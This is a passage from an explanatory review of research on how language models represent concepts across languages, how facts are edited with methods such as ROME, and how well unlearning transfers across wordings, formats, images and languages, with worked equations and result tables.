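Researchers disagree about whether the shared states are neutral between languages or are in effect English. Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to multilingual tasks and found that the middle layers favoured English words, before later layers shifted to words in the output language. They concluded that the models' concept space lies closer to English than to other languages. Schut and colleagues gave English a larger role, with evidence that models favour English-like representations whatever the input language. In the strongest version of this view, a model translates its input into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back.

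The averaging experiment can't distinguish between these views. If a model converted "Buch" and its Dutch, Spanish and Russian equivalents into the English "book", their average would also represent "book", and the model could still translate it.

Training a model without any English is a better test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another on equal parts of the other four languages. To measure how multilingual a feature $f$ is, they found the share $p_l(f)$ of its active text sequences that came from each language $l$ and calculated the entropy

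$$H(f)=-\sum_l p_l(f)\log p_l(f).$$

They scaled this so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all of them scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so a model doesn't need English to develop a shared space. Harrasse and colleagues trained only one type of model, with at most 178 million parameters, and their 4-layer models didn't show the pattern. This evidence is too limited to support their claim that the shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture.

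The training mixture still affected what the models learned. As the share of English rose, the overlap between English and the features specific to other languages grew from 77% to 84%. Among the non-English languages, the overlap was 89%.

Lindsey and colleagues think the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku contain multilingual features, but that English is the default output. For example, the features for largeness connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Output in other languages depends more on additional features that represent a particular word in a particular language.

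This could explain much of what Wendler and colleagues saw. The logit lens can only describe a state as a list of tokens. If a language-neutral state for largeness connects most strongly to the English word, the lens will return "large" even though the model has not translated anything. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2 leaned towards Chinese, so the favoured language is not always English. The evidence fits a shared space that leans towards the main training language better than it fits an English translation step.

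The language-specific layers near the output may matter more than this dispute to someone trying to remove a concept. Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features in the late layers and added those of another. This often made the correct word in the second language much more likely, although a fully correct prediction usually needed further changes. When they fine-tuned a model to improve its Arabic, German or Chinese, the late layers changed most. They conclude that a model's weaker performance in these languages comes less from missing shared circuits than from how the tokenizer splits words and how strongly the later features respond. A model that fails a question about Harry Potter in Arabic may therefore still have the knowledge but be unable to express it in that language.

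### Selected prompts and partial circuits

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The step from "opposite" to "large" seems to depend on where attention heads attend, which the method takes as given. According to Anthropic's summary, it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words.

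*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a convincing explanation can be wrong, since both probes and causal methods can produce one even for a network with random weights. This warning applies more to the labels and links in an attribution graph than to the swaps themselves, because a random network can't translate "lemon" or switch to the correct Chinese word for "book". Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of changing them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

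Fully explaining how a model works has proven difficult, and the Anthropic team no longer makes it the main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey described a shift to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. He also gave more urgent reasons for the change, including the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

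## Editing a fact and measuring how far the change spreads

Swapping a concept inside a running model lasts for one prompt. Knowledge editing changes the model's weights instead, so the new answer persists, and researchers can ask for it in any wording they like. Suppose a developer edits a model with the single sentence "Harry Potter goes to school at Durmstrang", a rival school in the novels. Several kinds of question then test how far the change has spread:

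| Test | Question | Answer if the edit worked fully |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which school is Harry Potter a pupil at? | Durmstrang |
| Other name | Where was the boy who lived educated? | Durmstrang |
| Other language | 哈利·波特在哪所学校上学? | 德姆斯特朗 (Durmstrang) |
| Consequence | Who is the headmaster of Harry Potter's school? | Igor Karkaroff |
| Reverse | Which orphan with a scar on his forehead goes to Durmstrang? | Harry Potter |
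| Different subject | Where did Prince Harry go to school? | Eton |

If the model stores facts under a concept, the edit should hold in paraphrases, under other names and in other languages. It still might not carry over to the fact's consequences or its reversal, because a model could have a single concept of Harry Potter and still store his school and his headmaster as two separate facts.

### How ROME writes a fact into one matrix

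Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Across 1,000 facts, they gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's token embeddings, which cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored hidden states from the noise-free run, one at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, and most of the effect at that position came through MLP layers.

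An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the hidden state into a list of neuron activities $k$. The second, $W$, turns those activities into the layer's output, $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which the key $k$ identifies the subject and the value $v$ holds the information stored about it.

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the memory already handles and the columns of $V$ their values. If $W$ fits these pairs as closely as possible, in the sense of least squares, then

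$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that still fits the old pairs as closely as it can but maps a new key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$:

$$\min_{\hat W}\|\hat WK-V\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*.$$

The standard method for such problems introduces a vector $\Lambda$ to enforce the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat WKK^\top = VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top.$$

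Subtracting the first equation from this one, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$. Therefore

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*},$$

where the value of $\Lambda$ follows from the requirement that $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one.

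Meng and colleagues compute $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activities at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. They find $v_*$ by searching for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "Pierre Curie is a". They estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

A toy example shows what the formula does. Let each key have two numbers, one that is active for anyone called Harry and one that is active for the wizard. "Harry Potter" has the key $(1,1)$, "Prince Harry" has $(1,0)$ and "the boy who lived" has $(0,1)$. The two numbers in each value stand for Hogwarts and Durmstrang. Suppose that

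$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This $W$ returns $(1,0)$, or Hogwarts, for both descriptions of the wizard and nothing for the prince. The 4 in $C$ means that the "Harry" number is in much heavier use across ordinary text. To move Harry Potter to Durmstrang, set $v_*=(0,1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,\,1)$, the denominator is 1.25, and $\Lambda=(-0.8,\,0.8)$, so

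$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Harry Potter" now gives exactly $(0,1)$. "The boy who lived" gives $(0.2,\,0.8)$, which is mostly Durmstrang, and the prince gets a small push towards a school he has nothing to do with, $(-0.2,\,0.2)$. In general, another key $k$ receives a share of the edit equal to

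$$\alpha(k)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*},$$

which is 0.8 for "the boy who lived" and 0.2 for the prince. Without $C^{-1}$, both would receive 0.5. An edit therefore spreads to whatever has a similar key, whether the similarity comes from a shared meaning or a shared word.

### ROME's original scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." They counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects, such as other physicists.

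| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

These results were impressive in 2022 because the other methods either failed on paraphrases or changed the answers for other subjects. The edited model also wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine", although it hadn't been asked about medicine.

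However, the paraphrases changed only the wording around the subject's name. ROME's key comes from the end of the name, so any question containing "Pierre Curie" should produce a similar key. The 96.4% score is good evidence that the edit doesn't depend on the question's phrasing, but a model that stored its facts under the string "Pierre Curie" could score just as well.

### Where a fact seems to be, and where editing works

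ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in layer 18, close to where the tracing experiment had found the largest MLP effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts are stored.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with editing success at the same layers and found that the tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer predicted success much better. This remained true even when they designed a form of editing to match the tracing experiment more closely. Wang and Veitch later found that edits to attention heads' outputs worked about as well on randomly chosen heads as on heads selected by localisation.

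The two sets of results are compatible. Some layers may suit editing for nearly every fact. The averages for tracing and editing would then peak in similar layers, even if tracing a particular fact is little help in choosing where to edit it. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, because later attention heads read the sum of what those layers produce. If so, an edit in layer 18 can outweigh a fact stored in layer 12. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, agree, and describe the edited layer as where such methods write, which need not be where the fact was stored. Someone who wants to remove a fact therefore can't assume that overwriting the answer has deleted the original.

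Chen and colleagues found that localising the same fact with two different phrasings can identify different neurons. This is consistent with storage that depends partly on wording, but the two phrasings could also retrieve one stored fact through different neurons.

### Consequences of an edited fact

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether a model adjusts related facts after an edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also say that Prince is Nicholas's sibling. It should include Nicholas when asked for the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson", Prince's full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should not change, and it should still list his real sister, Tyka Nelson. The researchers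 counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit.

Three editing methods, including ROME, averaged between 38% and 66% correct across models. When the question used another name for the subject, they scored at least 86.8% in every setting. This result bears most directly on whether models store concepts or strings, and it favours concepts, although some of the other names, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", share a word with the original.

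Logical consequences were much harder to get right, especially for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of them right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. By that reasoning, Harry Potter would be among the hardest characters to edit consistently.

When Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 29 points higher than it did after ROME. The failures therefore don't show that the models were unable to draw the conclusions. In a sample of 200 failures on LLaMA after ROME, the model gave its old answer only 20.5% of the time. In 45% of cases it wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. ROME seems to have damaged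 the related facts, because an edit that had failed to reach them would have left the old answers in place.

Even if a model stores concepts, a perfect edit to one fact might leave the facts that follow from it unchanged. An address book has one entry for each person, but changing someone's employer in it doesn't update their work telephone number. Failures to update these related facts are therefore better evidence about how models store them, and how crudely ROME edits them, than about whether storage depends on wording.

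More recent work separates the changes an edit should cause from those it should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing the US president from Biden to Trump, which should also change the First Lady but not the capital or the currency. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes changes to other facts about the edited subject from changes to apparently unrelated facts whose hidden states are similar. It uses the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states to predict whether editing one will disturb the other, much as the formula for $\alpha$ would suggest.

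### Edits made in one language

Verma and colleagues edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English, then asked the model about them in four other languages. The table shows how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. AlphaEdit is a later method related to ROME that restricts each change to directions the model's existing knowledge barely uses.

| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
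|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |

AlphaEdit's edits seem to carry over well to German and poorly to the other three languages. But the measure can overstate transfer, because a model that has barely learned a fact in Hindi may assign similar probabilities to the old and new answers and could score near 50% without any transfer. ROME's edits scored higher in German than in English, the language of the edit, so the figures must partly reflect something other than how far the edit spread.

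To find out why transfer fails, Verma and colleagues measured $\alpha$ between English and the other languages. It reached about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu, so asking the question in either of those two languages barely activated the edit.

A larger $\alpha$ would not be enough, because the value also has to suit the other language. Let $r_1$ be the change in output that the English edit writes, and $r_2$ the change that an edit in the second language would have needed. The second language receives only $\alpha r_1$, which leaves a gap of $r_2-\alpha r_1$. Splitting $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$, of size $\gamma r_1$, and a part $r_2^\perp$ at right angles to it gives

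$$\frac{\|r_2-\alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

Making the English edit stronger or weaker can shrink the first term but not the second, which was the main obstacle. Verma and colleagues then trained the model to bring its states for different languages closer together. This raised $\alpha$ substantially, but transfer improved only partly and the model got somewhat worse at other tasks.

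Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) found even less transfer in *CLM-Bench*. They wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese first, many about Chinese history and literature, to avoid the obscure foreign names in translated tests. After 1,000 edits in Chinese with MEMIT, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once, Llama3-8B scored 63.2% on the edited facts in Chinese and 19.6% in English. After edits in English, it scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese.

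The 44.4% probably doesn't show partial transfer, because the score counts matching tokens and a wrong answer can still score above zero. With another method, PMET, this model scored about 20% in English and 42–43% in Chinese whichever language Hu and colleagues edited in. This suggests that PMET changed the model very little and that an unedited model would score about the same. If so, MEMIT's edits hardly transferred between the languages in either direction. Hu and colleagues could also give the model one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English, and the two edits changed the hidden states in nearly perpendicular directions.

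This is hard to reconcile with the swaps in which a state from a German prompt made Llama-2 write the right word in Chinese. One possible explanation is that $\alpha$ compares whole keys, and a key can contain a shared concept along with much that is specific to one language. Another is that these methods choose $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model produce the new answer as particular tokens, so the vector may encode the English word as well as the fact. Two such vectors could be perpendicular mostly because they lead to different words.

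*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can spread to languages that the edits didn't use. In its example, the model is edited in English to say that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then asked in Spanish where he worked. His name is spelled the same in both languages, which may help. Ifergan and colleagues found that edits transfer better between languages with the same script, and Verma and colleagues saw the most transfer in German, which shares its alphabet with English. But closely related languages also tend to share a script, so these results can't fully separate the effect of spelling from that of grammar and vocabulary.

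### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact that it recalls in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. On new questions that kept this order, giving the description and asking for the name, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time. When the questions gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the same order and zero in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

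Real facts show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, which could lower the second figure, but Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-1 models without such training. All of these models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

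What GPT-3 learned was independent of wording but worked in only one direction. It answered nearly all of the new questions that kept the original order, which a model that stored only strings should have failed. The reversal failure on its own would look like strong evidence for strings, since "A is B" and "B is A" can mean the same thing. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs the correct inverse relation, because "Harry Potter is a wizard" doesn't imply that a wizard is Harry Potter. ROME's view of an MLP layer predicts one-way learning, because a matrix that turns the key for a name into the value for a description doesn't automatically turn the description back into the name. Meng and colleagues had already noted that reversing a fact about the Space Needle takes a second edit.

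Changing the training data can reduce the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about Alice's husband, yet a model with 1 billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals to 50%. They also proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that training on the forward facts alone leaves the weights for the reverse direction uninformative. With the extra sentences, the simplest weights that fit the data also link the husband back to Alice.

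Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether a model that can reverse a fact has stored it once or twice. They trained Gemma-3 4B to fill in hidden parts of a sentence before repeating it, which raised its accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities from near zero to 45.0%. Accuracy fell back to zero when they never hid the first name in the sentence. The model's states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear probe could not tell such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores two entries for each fact.

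That conclusion is plausible but slightly stronger than the evidence supports. They recorded each state just before the model answered, and the two directions have different answers, so the states would differ somewhat even if the model had stored the fact once. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a deeper cause, that a model represents an entity differently when reading about it than when predicting it. If so, a model can have a concept of Harry Potter that holds across many phrasings and still lack a single state for him that it uses for both reading and predicting. A developer who removes the answer to "Who is Harry Potter?" would have to check separately that the model can no longer name him from a description.

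### Shared words and the limits of the tool

In a recent experiment, Rizwan and colleagues tested how wording affects the spread of an edit. They edited facts with AlphaEdit, then asked the model about other subjects, for which its answers should not have changed. Some prompts shared most of their words with the edited sentence, and others asked the same question in different words. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of the prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording. A new answer from the edits appeared among the 50 most likely tokens 8.5% of the time with similar wording and 4.3% with different wording.

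Shared words made the side effects worse. But about half of the top answers changed even when the wording was different, so most of the damage had some other cause.

Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word and measured the side effects on the other sense. Ordinary ROME scored 0.519 for selectivity. Restricting the edit to neurons that respond differently to the two senses raised the score to 0.540, while using only neurons that respond alike to both gave 0.512. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small. Editing another sense of "Harry" this way would probably still affect the model's predictions about Prince Harry.

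These failures are stronger evidence that edits are crude than that storage depends on form. ROME and similar methods insert a new fact using the key for one name in one language, and the fact spreads to prompts that produce similar keys. The model learned the original fact very differently, often from thousands of texts with many wordings, and perhaps in several languages. If an edit made in English doesn't change the answer in Chinese, the edit was tied to English, but the original fact may not have been. The dependence on script and shared words is evidence that form affects the keys, but to learn how widely the original knowledge is shared, researchers have to try removing it.

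## Unlearning tested on other wordings, formats and languages

In unlearning, a developer trains a model further so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. The training uses a forget set of text or questions about the subject, and usually a retain set covering knowledge the model should keep. A forget set can contain only some of the possible phrasings, so researchers test how far the forgetting extends to others.

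### The usual objective

For questions $q$ with answers $a$, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(q,a)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid q)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(q,a)\in R}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid q)\big],$$

where $F$ is the forget set, $R$ the retain set and $\theta$ the model's weights. The first term shrinks as the forget-set answers become less probable. The second grows if the retain-set answers become less probable too, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Training with both terms is called gradient difference, and training with only the first is called gradient ascent.

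The first term has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it as much as cutting the probability from 1 to 0.01, so training keeps pushing long after the answer has become unlikely, and this can wreck the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids the problem with a different loss, which Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, give as

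$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{(q,a)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the model before unlearning. With $\beta=1$, the loss starts at 1.39 and is down to 0.02 once the answer has 1% of its old probability, so there is almost nothing to gain by going further.

Other methods teach the model to refuse. Rejection tuning trains it to reply "I don't know" to questions about the subject. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer such a reply over the true answer.

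All these methods change the probability of particular outputs after particular inputs. Whether the effect extends to other inputs and outputs depends on how the model stores information.

### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7b forget the novels. They explain why simply penalising the model for predicting the books' text works badly. If a passage reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mostly teaches the model to stop putting names after "my name is". If training makes "Ron" less likely after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model answers "Hermione" instead.

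They wanted the model to predict what it would have predicted if it had never read the books. To estimate this, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms from the novels with a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the altered text through the original model and recorded its scores for each next token, $v_{\text{sub}}$. They also trained a second copy of the model on more Harry Potter text, so that its scores on the unaltered text, $v_{\text{more}}$, would be unusually high for anything specific to the books. The target scores were

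$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{sub}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{more}}-v_{\text{sub}}),$$

with $\alpha=5$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the tokens that the extra training had favoured. They then trained the original model on the real text of the books, with the highest-scoring generic token as the correct answer at each position.

Eldan and Russinovich considered replacing the embedding of "Harry" with that of a name like "Jon", but rejected this because a user could write "Jon" in the prompt and swap the names back in the reply. They wanted to cut the link between the concepts of Harry Potter and magic, but they used a list of strings to do it.

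The training took about one GPU hour. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 0.026. The model now described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it could complete a definition with "Mudblood", an insult from the novels. They released the model so that others could look for more leaks.

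Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried about a dozen prompts on the unlearned Llama-2. Two of the first ten replies named Harry Potter, one of which explained "muggle" as a word from the Harry Potter books "by Terry Pratchett". In a later test, he asked why a real man called Harry Potter might find his name a burden, and the model described the famous character and called him "The Boy Who Lived". Descriptions that avoided the novels' vocabulary did not elicit references to Harry Potter. For example, a question about a boy who survived an attack by an evil wizard led to a story about a ten-year-old called Jack. But Shostack did not give the same prompts to the original Llama-2, which might have missed the allusion too.

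Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They suspected that the familiarity score overstated how well the method worked, because a model can only score highly by writing terms from the novels, and the training had taught it to avoid those terms. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions, and only a little worse on questions with two possible answers. For the easier two-answer questions, linear probes could read the correct answer from the unlearned model's hidden states as accurately as from the original's. The unlearned model was also less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology.

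The evidence from other languages is mixed. When Lynch and colleagues translated the familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model scored below the original, which suggests that some of the effect carried over. But the original did poorly in both languages, which left little room for a difference. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of the unlearned model correctly explaining in Russian who Harry Potter is. Both findings can be true, since the average score can fall while the model retains the most basic facts.

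The experiment mostly changed how the model continues Harry Potter text. That was useful for someone worried about a model reproducing the novels, but the model could still answer questions about them.

### The same fact in another format

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured how much the effect of unlearning depends on the format of the question. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, and then tested the same kind of facts in four formats. The model had to answer a direct question, fill in a blank, choose the letter of the correct option, or spell the answer one character at a time, which meant using tokens that the training had not suppressed.

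The table gives the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer. The first figure in each cell is for the people the model was supposed to forget, and the second is for facts it was supposed to keep.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% / 8% | 49% / 21% | 20% / 8% | 15% / 4% |
| NPO | 47% / 6% | 53% / 21% | 20% / 7% | 17% / 5% |
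| Rejection tuning | 58% / 48% | 34% / 29% | 6% / 5% | 19% / 14% |
| DPO | 49% / 33% | 27% / 20% | 4% / 1% | 12% / 6% |

Rejection tuning and DPO used question-and-answer pairs, and they worked best on direct questions and hardly at all on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO used running text about each person. They worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank questions as on direct questions, but much worse when the answer required different tokens.

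Rejection tuning had the largest effect on direct questions about the targets, but it did nearly as much damage to answers it should have preserved. It seems to have taught the model to refuse questions in general more than to forget targets such as Stephen King.

Multiple choice somewhat exaggerates the contrast between formats, because a model can pick the right letter by chance even without the relevant knowledge. If each question had four options, the probability of the right letter should fall no lower than about 25%. Gradient ascent would then have achieved 31% of the possible reduction, instead of the 20% in the table, and rejection tuning would have achieved 9%. Measured this way, the results still depend on format, but less.

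Ye and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B, where NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80%. But it also cut the probability of spelled-out answers about everything else by 72%, which suggests excessive forgetting rather than good generalisation. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends testing with open questions as well as multiple choice, partly because multiple-choice tests can miss this.

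### Scientific claims and reworded questions

A scientific claim is closer to an idea than a birth date is, and a developer may have good reason to remove a claim if the journal retracts the paper. Paul and colleagues extracted claims from papers in the training data of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and wrote up to eight questions about each. The formats included multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank, and questions about whether one statement explains another. They split the questions into two sets about the same claims, ran gradient difference on one set and tested the model on both. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, before and after unlearning.

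| Source of claims | Set used for unlearning | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1 | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 |
| Computer science | 2 | 94 → 78 | 89 → 84 |
| Medicine | 1 | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 |
| Medicine | 2 | 79 → 69 | 66 → 32 |
| Retracted papers | 1 | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 |
| Retracted papers | 2 | 88 → 55 | 85 → 44 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting barely transfers from one set to the other, and four of the six rows support this. In the second row, however, scores fell further on the set left out of training than on the set used for training, and in the last row the two fell by similar amounts. Under a more lenient score, set 1 dropped less in both of these rows (98 to 92 in computer science), so the model may have been giving some correct answers in slightly different words. In the last row, exact answers about earlier research that the papers cite also fell,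 from 87% to 68%, so some of the apparent transfer was general damage.

Llama-3-8B had the same problem. NPO with a retain set reduced the model's exact answers on both sets of medical questions, from 72% to 27% on the set used for training and from 56% to 15% on the other. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped from 65 to 47.

Unlearning seems to carry over much better to reworded questions than to questions in a new format. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote three new versions of every question in their forget set and kept them out of training. Across six unlearning methods, the average score on the new versions was between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher than on the originals. A model that had only learned not to answer the training sentences would have scored much higher on the new versions. The model therefore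 loses more than its answers to those sentences, and the failures that Ye and colleagues found come mainly from changing the kind of answer the model must produce.

### From a name to a picture

Some models read images as well as text, so a question can identify a person by photograph instead of by name or description. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could recognise from both a name and a photograph. They trained the models to forget facts about these subjects using either text alone or text with a picture, in which "the person in the picture" replaced the name. They then asked each question both ways, with a different photograph from the one used in training.

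The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for Qwen3-VL-8B with NPO, when training could change all the weights. Accuracy started at 81–85%.

| Unlearned with | Asked with | Facts to forget | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Name | 35.3 | 14.9 |
| Name | Picture | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Picture | Picture | 37.4 | 14.7 |
| Picture | Name | 22.2 | 12.5 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that forgetting transferred better from pictures to names than from names to pictures, which held for all four methods they tried. The last column of the second row shows that, after unlearning by name, scores on picture questions about the targets fell no more than scores on other picture questions, so none of that 11.6-point fall was specific to the facts the model was supposed to forget. A developer who removed Harry Potter using only text might find that the model can still answer questions about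 him when shown a frame from one of the films.

It isn't clear why pictures work better as a starting point for unlearning. One possible explanation is that unlearning by name can succeed by changing how the model reacts to the name, which doesn't affect a photograph, while unlearning from a photograph has to change what happens after the model has recognised the person. The experiment doesn't test this.

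Unlearning also had less effect when questions asked for a fact indirectly. On questions that required the model to combine two facts, unlearning by name with NPO lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 53.1%, about half the drop on direct questions.

### Unlearning in one language and asking in another

Most studies of unlearning across languages use translations of TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns these facts only when researchers fine-tune it on them, so they know exactly what it learned, and in which language, before they remove some of the facts.

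Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues taught Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, the facts in ten languages, including English, French, Hindi and Indonesian. They then removed the facts about two authors in one language at a time. The forgetting mostly stayed in that language, with some spread between related or widely used languages such as English and French. This pattern hardly depended on the unlearning method. For example, results for gradient difference and NPO had a correlation of 0.91. Of the measures of language similarity they compared, grammatical similarity best predicted how far forgetting spread.

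This result may not be evidence for strings, because the model was trained on every fact once in each of ten languages. It could have stored a separate copy of each fact for each language, in a form that doesn't depend on exact wording. Removing the Hindi copy would then leave the French one intact.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, avoided this by teaching the facts in only one language. They tested every combination of English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish for teaching the facts, unlearning them and asking about them. Their main unlearning method was DPO with refusals, and an automatic judge scored whether an answer meant the same as the correct one, on a scale up to 100.

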